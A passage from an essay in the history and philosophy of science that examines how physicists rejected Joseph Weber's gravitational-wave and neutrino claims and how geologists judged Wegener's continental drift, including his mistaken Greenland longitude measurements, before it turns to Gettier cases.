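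Physicists could also have explained the disagreement without saying that anyone was wrong. The detectors differed in their metal, electronics, statistics and frequency. If physicists had trusted both Weber and the groups that searched at other frequencies, they could have concluded that the waves were confined to Weber's frequency, though his own disc at 1,030 Hz already counted against that. Collins therefore holds that physicists decide whether the waves exist and what they are like in a single decision.

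According to Collins, the dispute ended because one physicist, Richard Garwin of IBM, campaigned to end it. Most of the groups that found nothing had published cautiously, since a null result might reflect their own lack of skill. Collins says Garwin was the first to state in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and that others then did the same. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace".

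The interviews show that physicists used social cues, but not that they lacked scientific criteria. As Feiten objects, people can use non-scientific criteria even when scientific ones exist. A busy physicist may judge a colleague by reputation because checking the work himself would take months. A gravitational-wave researcher who reviewed one of Collins's books for Physics World also warned that Collins could easily read more into recorded remarks than people meant. Some of the interviews took place in 1972, when physicists had much less evidence than they did by 1975. No one had yet found the error in Weber's program or the four-hour error in his clocks, and the Munich and Frascati bars had not yet run.

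Garwin's bluntness probably did speed up the rejection of Weber's claims. But a campaign can also be a sound argument, and Garwin's letter to Physics Today made claims about a computer program and a filter that other people could check. In their 2016 joint paper on their quarrel, Franklin and Collins also note that a panel discussion at a Tel Aviv conference in June 1974 fills 56 pages of the proceedings, and that Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of a page. That is some evidence that physicists had other reasons for doubting Weber.

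### Franklin's reply

Franklin mainly argues that physicists can test an instrument without relying on the disputed result. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Slobodan Perovic, lists several ways to do this, including calibration, in which an experimenter checks that the instrument reproduces something already known.

Weber's critics calibrated their bars with artificial pulses of known energy, which their detectors registered. They also exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. But Weber complained in Physics Today that two of the laboratories that analysed his best-known tape had made larger errors than his own group, and that it took 14 months for everyone to reach reasonable agreement.

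Weber could also argue that his critics had missed his waves because they analysed their data differently. He preferred a nonlinear program, which followed only the energy of the bar's vibration, while most critics used a linear one, which also followed its phase, meaning where the bar was in each cycle. Some critics then ran his kind of program on their own data and still found nothing.

Franklin adds that neither Weber nor critics using his program could detect the calibration pulses. This seems too strong, because a plot in Weber's 1976 paper shows his program responding to an artificial pulse of energy *kT*. Weber did admit that the linear program was better at finding short pulses, the kind most physicists expected from gravitational waves. He concluded that the real pulses must be longer than expected. Collins described this move, in which a physicist protects the existence of a phenomenon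 by changing its properties. But Weber's conclusion led to a new prediction, and when Ronald Drever of Glasgow looked for longer pulses, he found none.

Drever's group also tested Weber's 1970 suggestion that a bar might hold energy, locked into its metal when it formed, that a gravitational wave might release. A weak wave could then produce a large signal, which would have largely resolved the problem that his bursts seemed to need enormous energy.

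In one test, Drever's group gave a detector pulses too weak to cross its threshold. If the metal amplified weak signals, some should have become visible, but none did in two months. In the other, the group sent in trains of five equal pulses, each strong enough to detect. If each pulse released stored energy and the metal was slow to recover, the first should have looked bigger than the fifth, but the heights did not change significantly. The group concluded that there was no important amplification "in this detector". The group's bars were not Weber's, so this did not rule out amplification in his, but Weber had never explained why amplification would help his bars and not other people's.

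### Does a real wave act like a calibration pulse?

Collins replies that calibration assumes the artificial signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real one. This is usually trivially true, so nobody notices the assumption. Here it was open to question, because the critics' pulse came from an electrical force at one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar at once. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept such pulses. He could even have rejected tests that used the gravity of a nearby moving weight, because the changing pull of a weight is not a wave. Weber later took this line in an interview that Cardiff University has put online, saying that "the most important calibration hasn't been done", meaning one with a pulsed source that acts on the whole bar as a wave does.

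Franklin grants part of this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, where he calls the gravitational-wave case untypical because the artificial signal is clearly adequate in most experiments.

Collins is right that the resemblance between calibration pulses and real waves is an auxiliary assumption, and it matters more than Franklin's list of null results suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist starts with a credence of 0.5 in Weber's claim and is 80% sure that real waves act on a bar as the pulses do. If that assumption holds, a calibrated detector has a 98% chance of registering Weber's waves, and if it fails, the detector misses them entirely. If Weber's waves are real, the probability that the detector finds nothing is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.02), or 0.216. If they are not, it is about 1. One null result therefore lowers the credence from 0.5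 to about 0.18. Four more from similar detectors lower it only to 0.17, because all five miss the waves if the assumption is false.

The Munich and Frascati result did not depend on the assumption in the same way. Those bars were close copies of Weber's, so a real wave should have affected both in the same way. If the physicist gives them a 90% chance of seeing what Weber saw, assuming his waves were real, their null result lowers the credence from 0.17 to about 0.02. Weber could not easily argue that the waves had stopped, because some of the data he published in his defence came from December 1973, in the middle of their run.

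Calibration pulses also test only whether a detector misses real signals, not whether it reports signals that are not there. The clock error had shown that Weber's method could produce false signals, and that conclusion does not depend on knowing what a gravitational wave does to a bar. The regress therefore gives Weber some defence against other people's null results, but almost none against the evidence that his own method produced false alarms.

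Collins denies that he ever said Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He and Franklin now say they disagree about historical method and about what particular people intended. Collins has shown that Weber could go on arguing against the critics' experiments without contradicting logic. But by 1975 a reasonable person could no longer think Weber was probably right, so physicists had good grounds to dismiss him.

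### What the detection of 2015 adds

LIGO's detection cannot show that Weber's coincidences were real, because his bars were far too insensitive to register waves like those LIGO detected. Physicists judging his claims in 1975 could not have used it either. But it does show what a claim needed to succeed. According to Collins, physicists had before then made about half a dozen other claims with detectors more sensitive than Weber's, and the field had rejected them all.

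LIGO's signal reached the second observatory 7 milliseconds after the first, within the 10 milliseconds that a wave travelling at the speed of light could take. It had the shape that general relativity predicts for two merging black holes. Physicists shifted one observatory's record in time against the other's, as Weber had done with his, and estimated that chance would produce such a match less than once in 203,000 years.

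Weber's bars could not have recorded such a shape. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the similar example of Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons. His crude telescope might have created spots of light, but it would hardly have created spots that went into eclipse and obeyed Kepler's laws. A fault in a detector might similarly produce a sudden jolt, but faults are very unlikely to produce the signal calculated for a merger in detectors at two sites.

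LIGO's managers had also tested whether their own teams could recognise a signal, by having false ones inserted into the detectors without telling the scientists who analysed the data. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, a graduate student who was on call recalls that one of these set off an automatic alert at 2:40 one morning in September 2010. The insertions moved the mirrors with a known force, so the test also relied on the assumption that a real wave would act like that push. Collins, who watched two of these exercises, argues that even here the data alone did not settle the matter, because the analysis depended on conventions that no calculation could prove correct. According to Physics World's *The ghost in the machine*, the collaboration votes on whether to publish a detection.

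That does not make the vote arbitrary, because analysts who do not know whether a signal is fake can fail the test by missing it. On the evening of Monday 14 September 2015, Collins assumed that the signal was another false alarm, but by Thursday he had started writing a book about it. He says that the regress no longer troubles physicists, because they can now judge a detector by whether it finds what others find.

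### The defence that hardly anyone answered

In 1976 Weber and his colleagues published a reply to the charge that he had adjusted his thresholds to create a signal. They counted coincidences at a series of thresholds in nine days of data from December 1973. At the lowest threshold, where chance gave about 10,000 coincidences, the excess was 2.1 standard deviations. At the highest, where chance gave 62, it was 3.0, and for some settings in between it was above 4. In a letter to *Nature* the next year, Weber listed his precautions against bias, including false signals that his group added to the data to check that the analysis would find them.

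This was a relevant answer to the charge, but it is weaker than it looks. Two readings that both pass a high threshold also pass every lower one, so a chance excess of strong coincidences would show up at many settings, and the results at different thresholds are not separate pieces of evidence. The paper also reported long periods in which Weber's program gave an excess of more than 4 standard deviations and the linear program gave essentially none. Weber explained that one strong pulse could make his program register several coincidences as the bar's vibration died away. James Levine of IBM pointed out that this would multiply noise just as much as signals.

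Levine made that point in a letter. Nobody answered the new data on thresholds in print. Franklin found 14 citations of the 1976 paper, three of them by Weber's own group, compared with 149 of Weber's 1970 paper. Collins wrote that the 1976 paper and the *Nature* letter "might just as well not have been written" for all the effect they had.

Franklin remarks that it is hard to see how another experimenter could have checked the 1976 paper's claim, since a null result stays null at any threshold. An outsider might have had to reanalyse Weber's data, and work on the earlier tape had already taken several laboratories 14 months. Physicists had good reason to think that another reanalysis would find another error. But they left a specific argument unanswered, so their neglect of the paper is not itself evidence that it was wrong.

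Physicists had stopped working on Weber's data but continued to study gravitational waves. Several papers cited his unconfirmed results as a reason to build better detectors. William Fairbank of Stanford had told Collins in 1972 that a bar cooled almost to absolute zero might detect the waves that theory predicted. If it could, he said, it would also show very clearly whatever Weber was seeing. This was a practical way round the regress, because nobody had to decide first whose existing bar worked properly. In 1982 the Stanford group reported the results of running its cooled bar for 74 days. It claimed no detection and gave an upper limit on how often pulses arrive.

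Weber cited that same paper in 1984 as confirming his results. He also cited a joint analysis by his group and one in Rome, which had found an excess of about 3.6 standard deviations over three days in July 1978, but not in the next five days. Hardly any other physicist agreed that either confirmed his results.

### The neutrino claim

Weber's 1984 paper also contained a new claim about neutrinos, particles that pass through ordinary matter almost without effect, so that detecting them took enormous instruments, such as a tank of 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. Weber calculated that a stiff, nearly perfect crystal would scatter them far more strongly. Scattering ordinarily grows with *N*, the number of atoms or nuclei in the target. Weber thought that in such a crystal it would grow with *N*², making it more than 10²⁰ times stronger in a crystal small enough to hold in the hand.

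Weber also reported experimental support. He hung two small sapphire crystals from a torsion balance, a device that twists when something pushes on one side of it, and lowered a radioactive source beside them. The balance turned away from the source, as it would if antineutrinos were pushing the crystal. He checked the apparatus with a lead weight, which attracted the crystal, and used a dummy source to test for the effects of heat. A programmer who did not know what result to expect processed the data, presumably because of the accusations Weber had faced over his bars. Weber later reported similar forces from a nuclear reactor and from the Sun.

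Theorists soon objected. Scattered waves reinforce one another across a whole crystal only if their wavelength is comparable to the crystal's size, and the neutrinos in Weber's first experiment had wavelengths about as long as the spacing between atoms. Several theorists showed that the effect would then grow only with *N*. Others pointed out that his reasoning should also apply to X-rays and neutrons, and that existing experiments with both ruled it out. One group noted that, if he were right, neutrinos from the Sun should warm the Earth by about 15 °C.

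Physicists tested the claim anyway. Franson and Jacobs wrote in 1992 that potentially important experiments should be repeated whether or not anyone understands the results. They hung two sapphire pendulums side by side, shielded half of each with another crystal, and watched for a twist at sunrise. Over 22 runs, the average twist was 0.0033 ± 0.0030 of what total scattering would produce, whereas Weber's result implied 0.86. In 1994 a group led partly by Eric Adelberger, who had found Weber's experiment "completely unconvincing", put the force from solar neutrinos at no more than 1/530 of Weber's figure. Tests published in 1995 and 2006 also found no effect.

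Franklin concludes that a scientist who loses credibility on one subject need not lose it on another. A referee who disbelieved Weber's 1988 paper on neutrinos still recommended it, because Weber had described and calibrated his apparatus, and because calling its result impossible would be "a very dangerous thing to say". This tolerance had limits, since only four tests of the neutrino claims appeared in about twenty years, far fewer than his gravitational-wave claims had prompted.

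Concern for LIGO's funding affected how physicists treated some of Weber's other late claims. He had extended the new theory to his bars, arguing that they were vastly more sensitive than anyone had thought, and he and the Rome group reported pulses from a supernova seen in 1987. If he was right, there was no need for LIGO. In the Cardiff interviews, Kip Thorne says the funding officer responsible for LIGO wanted a written rebuttal of the theory to show to outsiders. Bernard Schutz, who helped write a critique of the supernova claim, says everyone thought publishing it would help LIGO. Thorne also says he would have loved Weber to be right, and he had already examined the theory and found it badly flawed. The concern for funding explains the timing of the rebuttals but is no reason to doubt their physics.

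The two claims are hard to tell apart by looking only at Weber. He defended both with confidence for years, and his neutrino experiment had the better controls. Anyone who concluded from the waves' existence that his judgement was good would have been misled about the neutrinos. General relativity gave physicists reason to expect gravitational waves, while the ordinary theory of scattering and experiments with X-rays and neutrons gave them reason to reject the neutrino force. They could weigh these reasons without forming any opinion of Weber.

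## Wegener's continental drift: a real process with the wrong cause and the wrong speed

Wegener had several kinds of evidence that have to be judged separately, unlike Weber, whose evidence was all of one kind and all failed. Most of Wegener's geological evidence was good, but the forces he suggested were far too weak, and the measurement he thought had settled the question was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

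In 1910 Wegener noticed how well the two sides of the Atlantic match on a map, but he dismissed the idea that continents move as improbable. In the autumn of 1911 he came across fossil evidence for an old land connection between Brazil and Africa, and in January 1912 he presented his theory to geologists in Frankfurt. He published a book on it in 1915. *La Genèse des continents et des océans* (Wegener, 1937), the French translation of the book's last edition, sets out the theory in its final form. In this version, continents are blocks of light rock floating in denser rock, which also forms the ocean floor. They once formed a single landmass, which broke apart, and the pieces have been moving through the denser rock ever since, crumpling their front edges into mountains.

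### Coastlines, fossils and ice

Palaeontologists had found fossils of the same land animals and plants on continents now thousands of kilometres apart. Most of them explained this by land bridges, broad stretches of continent that had since sunk into the ocean. Geophysicists objected that continents are lighter than the rock beneath and float on it (isostasy), so a land bridge could not sink to the ocean floor. According to Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016), the rise and fall of land bridges would also have made the sea flood the continents and retreat again, and geologists found no record of such floods. Wegener's theory kept the land connection without requiring any land to sink.

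Wegener compared the continents to the pieces of a torn newspaper, whose edges can be fitted together to check whether the lines of print run across the tear. An example of a matching line is the mountain belt that reaches the coast in South Africa and seems to resume near Buenos Aires. He wrote that if one such match made the odds ten to one that his theory was right, six independent matches would make them a million to one.

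Multiplying the likelihood ratios works only if each line of evidence also counts against the rival explanations, and several did not. Animals could have walked across a land bridge that later sank, and a mountain belt could have run along it. The fossils and the mountain belts therefore had likelihood ratios near 1 against the land-bridge explanation, and multiplying them together added little support for drift. Alexander du Toit, the South African geologist who became one of Wegener's strongest supporters, conceded that land bridges could explain the distribution of animals almost as well as drift could.

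The coastlines were better evidence, because sinking land between two continents would not explain why their edges match. Traces of an ice age about 300 million years ago, in the Permo-Carboniferous period, were also better evidence. Geologists had found glacial debris lying on scratched rock in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had always been where they are now, ice sheets would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached into the tropics, while the north had almost none. Wegener's reconstruction puts these places together around a south pole near southern Africa, in an area no larger than the ice sheets of the last ice age covered.

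This evidence also made it possible to refute the theory. Geologists in the 1920s believed that a rock formation near Boston, the Squantum Tillite, was a glacial deposit of the same age, but Wegener's map put Boston near the equator. He and his father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, replied in 1924 that the geologists must have been wrong about either the formation's age or its glacial origin. That looked like special pleading, but decades later geologists redated the formation to a much earlier period.

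Some of the objections to the jigsaw fit were good. Wegmann (1948), in *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift in the Arctic Regions*, pointed out that someone who finds part of a fish's body and a fish's tail cannot assume that they came from the same fish. Before joining two stretches of folded rock, a geologist has to show that they were parts of one structure and that no other arrangement fits as well. Supporters of drift rarely showed this. Their maps put Scoresby Sund, a fjord in East Greenland, in places almost 1,300 km apart, and one supporter used different positions in different figures of the same book. Surveys had also found about 3 km of loose sediment at the edge of the British continental shelf, so part of the outline people were matching had built up after any split.

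In 1965 Edward Bullard and two colleagues at Cambridge answered part of this objection by using a computer to find the best fit along a contour partway down the continental slope. South America and Africa matched with gaps and overlaps typically less than 100 km wide. Geologists still cite the fit, the matching rocks and the traces of ancient ice as evidence that the southern continents were once together.

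Wegener's dates have held up less well. He assumed that the most recent 66 million years, as we now date them, had lasted only 20 million, although he knew that radioactive dating gave longer times. He therefore had the South Atlantic opening over 30 million years, where the modern figure is about 130 million. His error was much larger for Greenland and Europe, which he thought had separated 50,000 to 100,000 years ago. Geologists now put the separation at about 55 million years ago. One of his reasons for so recent a date, in 1912, was that mammoths and other animals of the dry steppe had lived in central Europe during the ice ages, which seemed impossible to him with an ocean so close.

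Such errors made the theory easier to attack. In 1943 the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson tested drift against the distribution of fossil mammals and found no support for it. His test was fair for an Atlantic that opened in the age of mammals, as Wegener had said the North Atlantic did, but it had little bearing on one that opened much earlier.

### Two forces that were too weak

Wegener suggested two forces that might move continents. He called the first *Polflucht*, or flight from the poles. The Earth is slightly flattened, so the direction of gravity changes a little with height. A floating continent's weight acts at its centre, while the buoyant push acts lower down, at the centre of the rock the continent displaces. The two forces don't quite line up, which leaves a small sideways force towards the equator. The second force was tidal drag. Friction in the tides slows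 the Earth's rotation, and Wegener thought it might hold the continents back slightly more than the rock beneath them, so that they lagged westwards.

The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated the strength of these forces, and Holmes reports his results in *Radioactivity and Earth movements*. Tidal drag would have to be 10 billion times stronger to cause drift, and at that strength it would stop the Earth turning in about a year. The pole-flight force reaches at most about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, the pressure under five centimetres of water.

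Jeffreys also argued that the rock deep in the Earth was too strong to let continents move. Pitch is viscous but has no strength, so it will eventually flow under even the lightest load, whereas steel has strength and will never bend permanently under a light load. Jeffreys thought that deep rock was more like steel, since mountains have stood for millions of years without flattening under their own weight. A range 5 km high presses on its base about 260,000 times as hard as the pole-flight force at its strongest. If rock can bear that load, the far weaker pole-flight force cannot push a continent through the ocean floor. According to the Linda Hall Library, Jeffreys gave drift one paragraph in an appendix to his 1924 book and called it "impossible".

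Critics also posed a dilemma. If the ocean floor is weaker than the continents, a moving continent will push through it without crumpling, and no mountains will form. If the floor is stronger, the continent cannot move. The geologist Franz Kossmat, quoted by the American Physical Society, argued that continents could not "simply plough through" the ocean floor.

Wegener had been relying on faulty data. *Wegener's thinking about the mechanism* (Jacoby, 2015) explains that measurements of his time suggested that ocean-floor rock softens at a lower temperature than continental rock. If so, a solid continent could move through an ocean floor that was close to melting. By the late 1920s it was clear that ocean-floor rock generally softens at a higher temperature than continental rock.

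Jeffreys was right about both forces, and right that continents do not plough through the ocean floor. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who believed in drift, agreed with him and called the pole-flight force "hopelessly inadequate". Jeffreys's claim about strength was doubtful. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, which Wegener had cited as a sign that the rock below can flow. Holmes used the same kind of evidence to estimate the viscosity of the deep rock. His highest figure was about 200 times too low to stop the rock from circulating, provided it had no strength. Jeffreys replied, in effect, that it had a little strength. The Earth's equator is not a perfect circle, and he inferred that strong rock must be holding up the bulge. Holmes thought instead that some active process was pushing central Africa up faster than the rock could settle.

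### What Wegener claimed for his forces, and what Holmes offered

Wegener was much less sure of the forces behind drift than of drift itself. In 1912 he wrote that scientists would have to establish the movements before they could hope to find the causes. According to *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s*, he is far more tentative in the pages on causes than elsewhere in the third edition of his book. In the last edition he says that the study of the forces is only beginning, but he makes an exception for the push towards the equator, so he still believed in one of the two forces that Jeffreys had dismissed.

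He also mentions currents in the deep rock, which others had proposed, and says they would explain the opening of the Atlantic well, but he was unsure whether the rock was fluid enough. He had come closer to the modern view in 1912, when he suggested that the floor of the Atlantic was tearing open along its central ridge and that hot rock was rising into the gap. By 1915 he had dropped this idea in favour of continents that float like rafts.

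In a 1931 paper, Holmes developed the idea of currents into a mechanism. Radioactive elements in rock give off heat. Even if the deep rock generates only 1/700 as much as ordinary basalt, the heat builds up faster than it can escape through the crust or volcanoes. Hot rock then rises, spreads out under the crust and sinks again, like water in a heated pan. Where a current rises beneath a continent and divides, it pulls the continent apart, and a new ocean floor forms in the gap. Where two currents meet and turn down, the crust above them thickens into dense rock and sinks. The continent rides on the current, so nothing has to push it through the ocean floor, which resolves the dilemma about weak and strong floors.

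Nobody could observe such currents in 1931, and Holmes had proposed them to explain drift, so his proposal was little evidence that drift had happened. It did show that drift needed no new physics. Geophysicists now accept that the deep rock circulates, though many think the weight of sinking ocean floor pulls the plates more than the currents below drag them. Holmes's sinking blocks of dense rock were a step towards that idea.

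### The longitudes of Greenland

Wegener also claimed to have a direct measurement of drift. If Greenland had separated from Europe within the last 100,000 years, it should be moving 11 to 21 metres a year, fast enough for surveyors to notice within a few decades. Because the movement was westward, it would change Greenland's longitude.

An observer finds longitude by comparing local time, measured from the stars, with the time at Greenwich at the same moment. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so each second of difference corresponds to 464 metres at the equator. The distance is smaller nearer the pole, about 200 metres at Qornoq in West Greenland and about 124 metres at Sabine Island, much further north on the east coast.

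The hard part of measuring longitude was finding the time at Greenwich. Nineteenth-century expeditions to Greenland calculated it from the Moon's position against the stars, which changes by only about half an arcsecond per second. An error of one arcsecond in that position therefore made the calculated time wrong by nearly two seconds, and put Sabine Island more than 200 metres too far east or west. Radio time signals removed this problem in the 1920s.

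| Years compared | Place | Source of Greenwich time | Apparent movement west | Metres a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1823 and 1870 | Sabine Island | Moon, both times | 420 m | 9 |
| 1870 and 1907 | Sabine Island area | Moon, both times | 1,190 m | 32 |
| 1873 and 1922 | Godthaab | Moon, then radio | 980 m | 20 |
| 1922 and 1927 | Qornoq | radio, both times | about 180 m | 36 |
| 1870 and 1932 | Sabine Island | Moon, then radio | 615 m | 10 |
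| 1927 and 1936 | Qornoq, same pillar | radio | practically none | about 0 |

While Wegener was first sketching the theory, he wrote to Johan Peter Koch, the cartographer of a Danish expedition on which they had both served, and asked whether the new longitudes differed from the old ones in the direction he hoped for. Koch replied that they did, but that he could not believe drift was the reason. He later came to see drift as the most plausible explanation, but still wrote, in a passage Wegmann quotes, that the research suffered from "very serious uncertainty" and that rates of 9 and 32 metres a year did not agree well.

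Wegener knew the main weakness of this evidence. He accepted Burmeister's objection that observations of the Moon can contain systematic errors, which affect every reading in the same way. Averaging does not reduce such errors, and the usual estimate of uncertainty does not include them. He replied that he had four independent comparisons and that all of them showed westward movement.

The four comparisons were not independent. Two used Koch's 1907 longitude, and the other two used P. F. Jensen's 1922 radio measurement. A single mistake in Koch's figure would have made two comparisons point west. If all the measurements had been equally unreliable and Greenland had not moved, the chance of four westward results would have been about one in nine. The size of the shifts was stronger evidence than their direction, but only if the error estimates could be trusted.

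Wegener declared that the 1927 result from Qornoq put the basic correctness of his theory beyond question. Jensen had measured the longitude there in 1922, and when a Danish lieutenant, Sabel-Jørgensen, repeated the measurement in 1927, it had changed by 0.9 seconds, nine times the stated error. Both men had used radio, but the instrument had changed between the two visits. Observers who mark by hand the moment a star crosses a wire tend to be consistently early or late, and only the new instrument removed this error. Wegener thought it extremely improbable that Jensen could have been off by as much as 0.9 seconds.

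Wegener's own book lists longitudes for the observatory at Tananarive in Madagascar, measured by radio in 1922 and 1925. They differ by 0.6 seconds, or about 260 metres, in the opposite direction to the supposed drift. Radio measurements from the early 1920s could evidently be wrong by more than half a second.

The book also shows that the large movements appear where the older measurement depended on the Moon. For Madagascar, comparing a lunar longitude from about 1890 with the radio longitudes gave a drift of 60 to 70 metres a year. Between Europe and North America, surveyors had sent time signals by telegraph cable since 1866. Wegener once calculated a drift of 4 metres a year there, but another scientist traced this to a faulty comparison, and better figures for 1872 to 1914 showed a change too small to establish. The apparent drift shrank when the method improved, as happened with Weber's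 coincidences.

After Wegener's death, his brother Kurt asked the Norwegian government to remeasure the longitude of Sabine Island. Hans Jelstrup did so in 1932 and published the result in *Détermination astronomique a Sabine-øya au Groenland oriental* (1933). He found a shift of 615 metres since 1870, or 10 metres a year. After allowing for every error he could think of, he still attributed 250 metres to real movement, about 4 metres a year. The Manchester Guardian's *Wegener Theory* reported the result in 1934 as new support for drift.

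Jelstrup's figure is hard to reconcile with Koch's. If both are right, Greenland had moved 1,190 metres west by 1907 and then moved almost 600 metres back by 1932. One of the figures must be wrong by hundreds of metres, and it is probably Koch's. But if a careful observer could be wrong by that much in 1907, with an estimated error of 250 metres, an observer in 1870 could have been too. Edmond Guyot reviewed all the available data in 1935 and found no proof of movement.

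The Danish Geodetic Survey settled the matter by remeasuring the longitude at Qornoq in 1936 from the same pillar it had used in 1927. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (J.W.W., 1939) quotes the Survey's director, Nørlund, who said that the two measurements gave practically the same result and that the old differences were most likely observational errors. If Greenland had been drifting at 36 metres a year, the longitude should have changed by 1.6 seconds of time between the two measurements, which is 200 times the error stated for 1927.

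Satellite measurements show that Greenland and Europe are moving apart by about 2 cm a year. In the nine years between the Danish measurements, they would have moved about 18 cm, or less than a thousandth of a second of longitude. With the 1927 instrument, surveyors would have needed about 80 years to see a change as large as their stated error. The Danish result therefore refuted a drift of 20 metres a year but was no evidence against the actual drift of 2 cm a year.

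Wegener predicted a drift of 11 to 21 metres a year and measured about 20, both about a thousand times too large. The two figures seemed to confirm each other because they agreed. The prediction was wrong because he misdated the split, and the measurement was wrong because of timing errors.

### What persuaded geologists

Wegmann noted in 1948 that most of the evidence that could decide the question lay under the sea. He reached no verdict and urged geologists to survey the ocean floor.

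The first new evidence came from rocks on land. When lava cools, magnetic minerals in it line up with the Earth's field. Averaged over thousands of years, the field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles. In between, its angle to the horizontal, *I*, depends on the latitude, λ:

tan *I* = 2 tan λ

A geologist can therefore work out the latitude at which a lava cooled. Lavas from western India that are about 66 million years old have an angle close to 50°, which means they formed about 30° from the equator. They formed south of it and now lie almost 20° north.

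The magnetism of rocks from one continent cannot show whether the continent moved or the magnetic pole did, so in the 1950s physicists compared rocks from several continents. If only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age in Europe and North America would indicate the same pole position. They indicated different positions, but the difference largely vanished when the physicists closed the Atlantic on the map. Wegener had argued for that arrangement from other evidence. Many geologists still doubted that rocks could preserve their magnetism reliably for so long.

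Evidence from the ocean floor was harder to doubt. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and ships towing magnetometers found stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism running parallel to the mid-ocean ridges. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge proposed that new floor forms at a ridge, records the field as it cools and then moves away on both sides. The stripes should then be symmetrical about the ridge, and their widths should be in proportion to the times between reversals, which geologists were working out from lavas on land. On a ridge that opens at 2 cm a year, each side moves 1 cm a year, so the latest reversal, 780,000 years ago, should appear 7.8 km from the crest on each side. By 1966 surveys had found such patterns, with one side almost a mirror image of the other.

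In plate tectonics, the theory that geologists adopted in the late 1960s, the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates. Most of the large plates include both continent and ocean floor, and the continents move only because the plates carry them. The floor of the Atlantic, for example, moves along with the Americas. Where plates converge, old ocean floor sinks back into the Earth, so almost none of the ocean floor is more than about 200 million years old. Ocean Science History describes the movement of continents in this theory as an epiphenomenon, or side effect. Hofbauer (2005) writes in *Alfred Wegener* that the modern theory has little in common with Wegener's apart from the basic idea.

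Some of Wegener's smaller ideas did better. The US Geological Survey's page *Alfred Lothar Wegener* credits the last edition of his book with the observation that shallower oceans are geologically younger. They are shallower because new ocean floor is hot and stands high, then sinks as it cools.

### Is a missing mechanism a reason to reject a pattern?

Geologists sometimes defend their predecessors by saying that Wegener had no mechanism. The best argument for this defence is that a mechanism limits which movements a theory allows. Without one, a supporter can move any continent at any time to account for any fossil. Wegmann complained that some biologists had Greenland going back and forth like a ferry, picking up passengers from other continents. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago called the theory "footloose" and less bound by awkward facts than its rivals. Wegener's supporters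 did have this freedom, and a theory that can fit almost anything gets little support from fitting the facts.

Physics also seemed more reliable, because scientists had tested the laws of motion and gravity far more thoroughly than any reconstruction of ancient coastlines. It is sensible to suspect that a pattern is a coincidence if it would require a force that does not exist.

However, scientists often establish that something happens well before they know why. Geologists accepted in the nineteenth century that ice sheets had covered northern Europe, but the cause was argued over for another century. Geologists also applied the demand for a mechanism inconsistently. Some rejected drift because it lacked a cause but kept their land bridges, although nobody knew of a force that could sink one and isostasy was a strong reason to think that nothing could. Geologists later accepted plate tectonics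 for its account of the movements while the driving forces were still in dispute.

In 1925 scientists knew so little about the Earth's interior that they probably would not have known the cause of drift even if drift were real, so the lack of a known cause was only weak evidence against it. Jeffreys raised a much more serious objection when he argued from the strength of rock that no cause could work, but his argument was only as reliable as its premise about rock.

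Suppose a geologist gave drift a credence of 0.5 on the geological evidence and was 80% sure that the deep rock was too strong to allow it. If the two were initially independent, there would be a 0.4 chance that both were true, a case that Jeffreys's argument rules out. That leaves a 0.1 chance that drift is real and the rock weak, and a 0.5 chance that drift is false. The credence in drift falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, a large drop that still leaves drift far from impossible.

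A geologist who knew the southern rocks well and started with a credence of 0.9 in drift should have ended at 0.64. Her credence that the deep rock was strong should have fallen from 0.8 to 0.29, because evidence that continents had moved was also evidence that the rock beneath them could flow. Jeffreys counted his physics against drift but gave the geological evidence almost no weight in judging whether the deep rock was strong.

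In the 1920s, the lack of a mechanism was a fair reason not to accept drift, but a poor reason to call it impossible or to decline to look further, and it became poorer once Holmes had published.

### How much of Wegener's theory survived

Later science confirmed a large and specific part of Wegener's claim. The continents have moved thousands of kilometres, they once formed a single landmass, and the Atlantic is the gap left by its breakup. These statements are much more definite than Prout's idea of a common ingredient in all atoms. Wegener was wrong about the forces, the speeds, the recent date he gave for Greenland's separation, and the idea that continents move through the ocean floor.

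Many of Wegener's critics, unlike most of Weber's, denied the part of his theory that turned out to be true. Jeffreys said that drift could not happen, and many geologists held that the continents and oceans had always been more or less where they are. Others rejected less, such as Nørlund, whose statement about the longitudes of Greenland is still correct.

Wegener's evidence from coastlines and traces of ice helped to establish continental drift, but his longitude measurements contributed nothing. The coastlines and ice had likelihood ratios above 1 all along, and they gave the physicists of the 1950s a definite arrangement of continents to test. They still support the theory, although it was the magnetic evidence that changed most geologists' minds.

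## Being right by luck

Wegener was right that Greenland and Europe are moving apart. But the longitude measurements that he thought had settled the matter would have looked much the same if Greenland had been standing still, so his evidence, though it looked good, had no connection with the truth of his belief.

Philosophers call such situations Gettier cases, after the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, who described two of them in a three-page paper in 1963. Until then, most philosophers had thought that a person knows something if it is true and he believes it with good reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells one of Gettier's counterexamples. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though she has no idea where Brown is. Jones has sold the Ford and is driving a rented car,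 but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but hardly anyone who has written about the case thinks it counts as knowledge.

Bertrand Russell gave an example of the same kind before Gettier, and *Science Progresses with Gettier-Like Cases* (Norton, 2025) includes a version of it. A man crossing a town square sees that the tower clock reads noon and reasonably believes it is noon. The clock stopped long ago at twelve, but he happens to have looked at noon.

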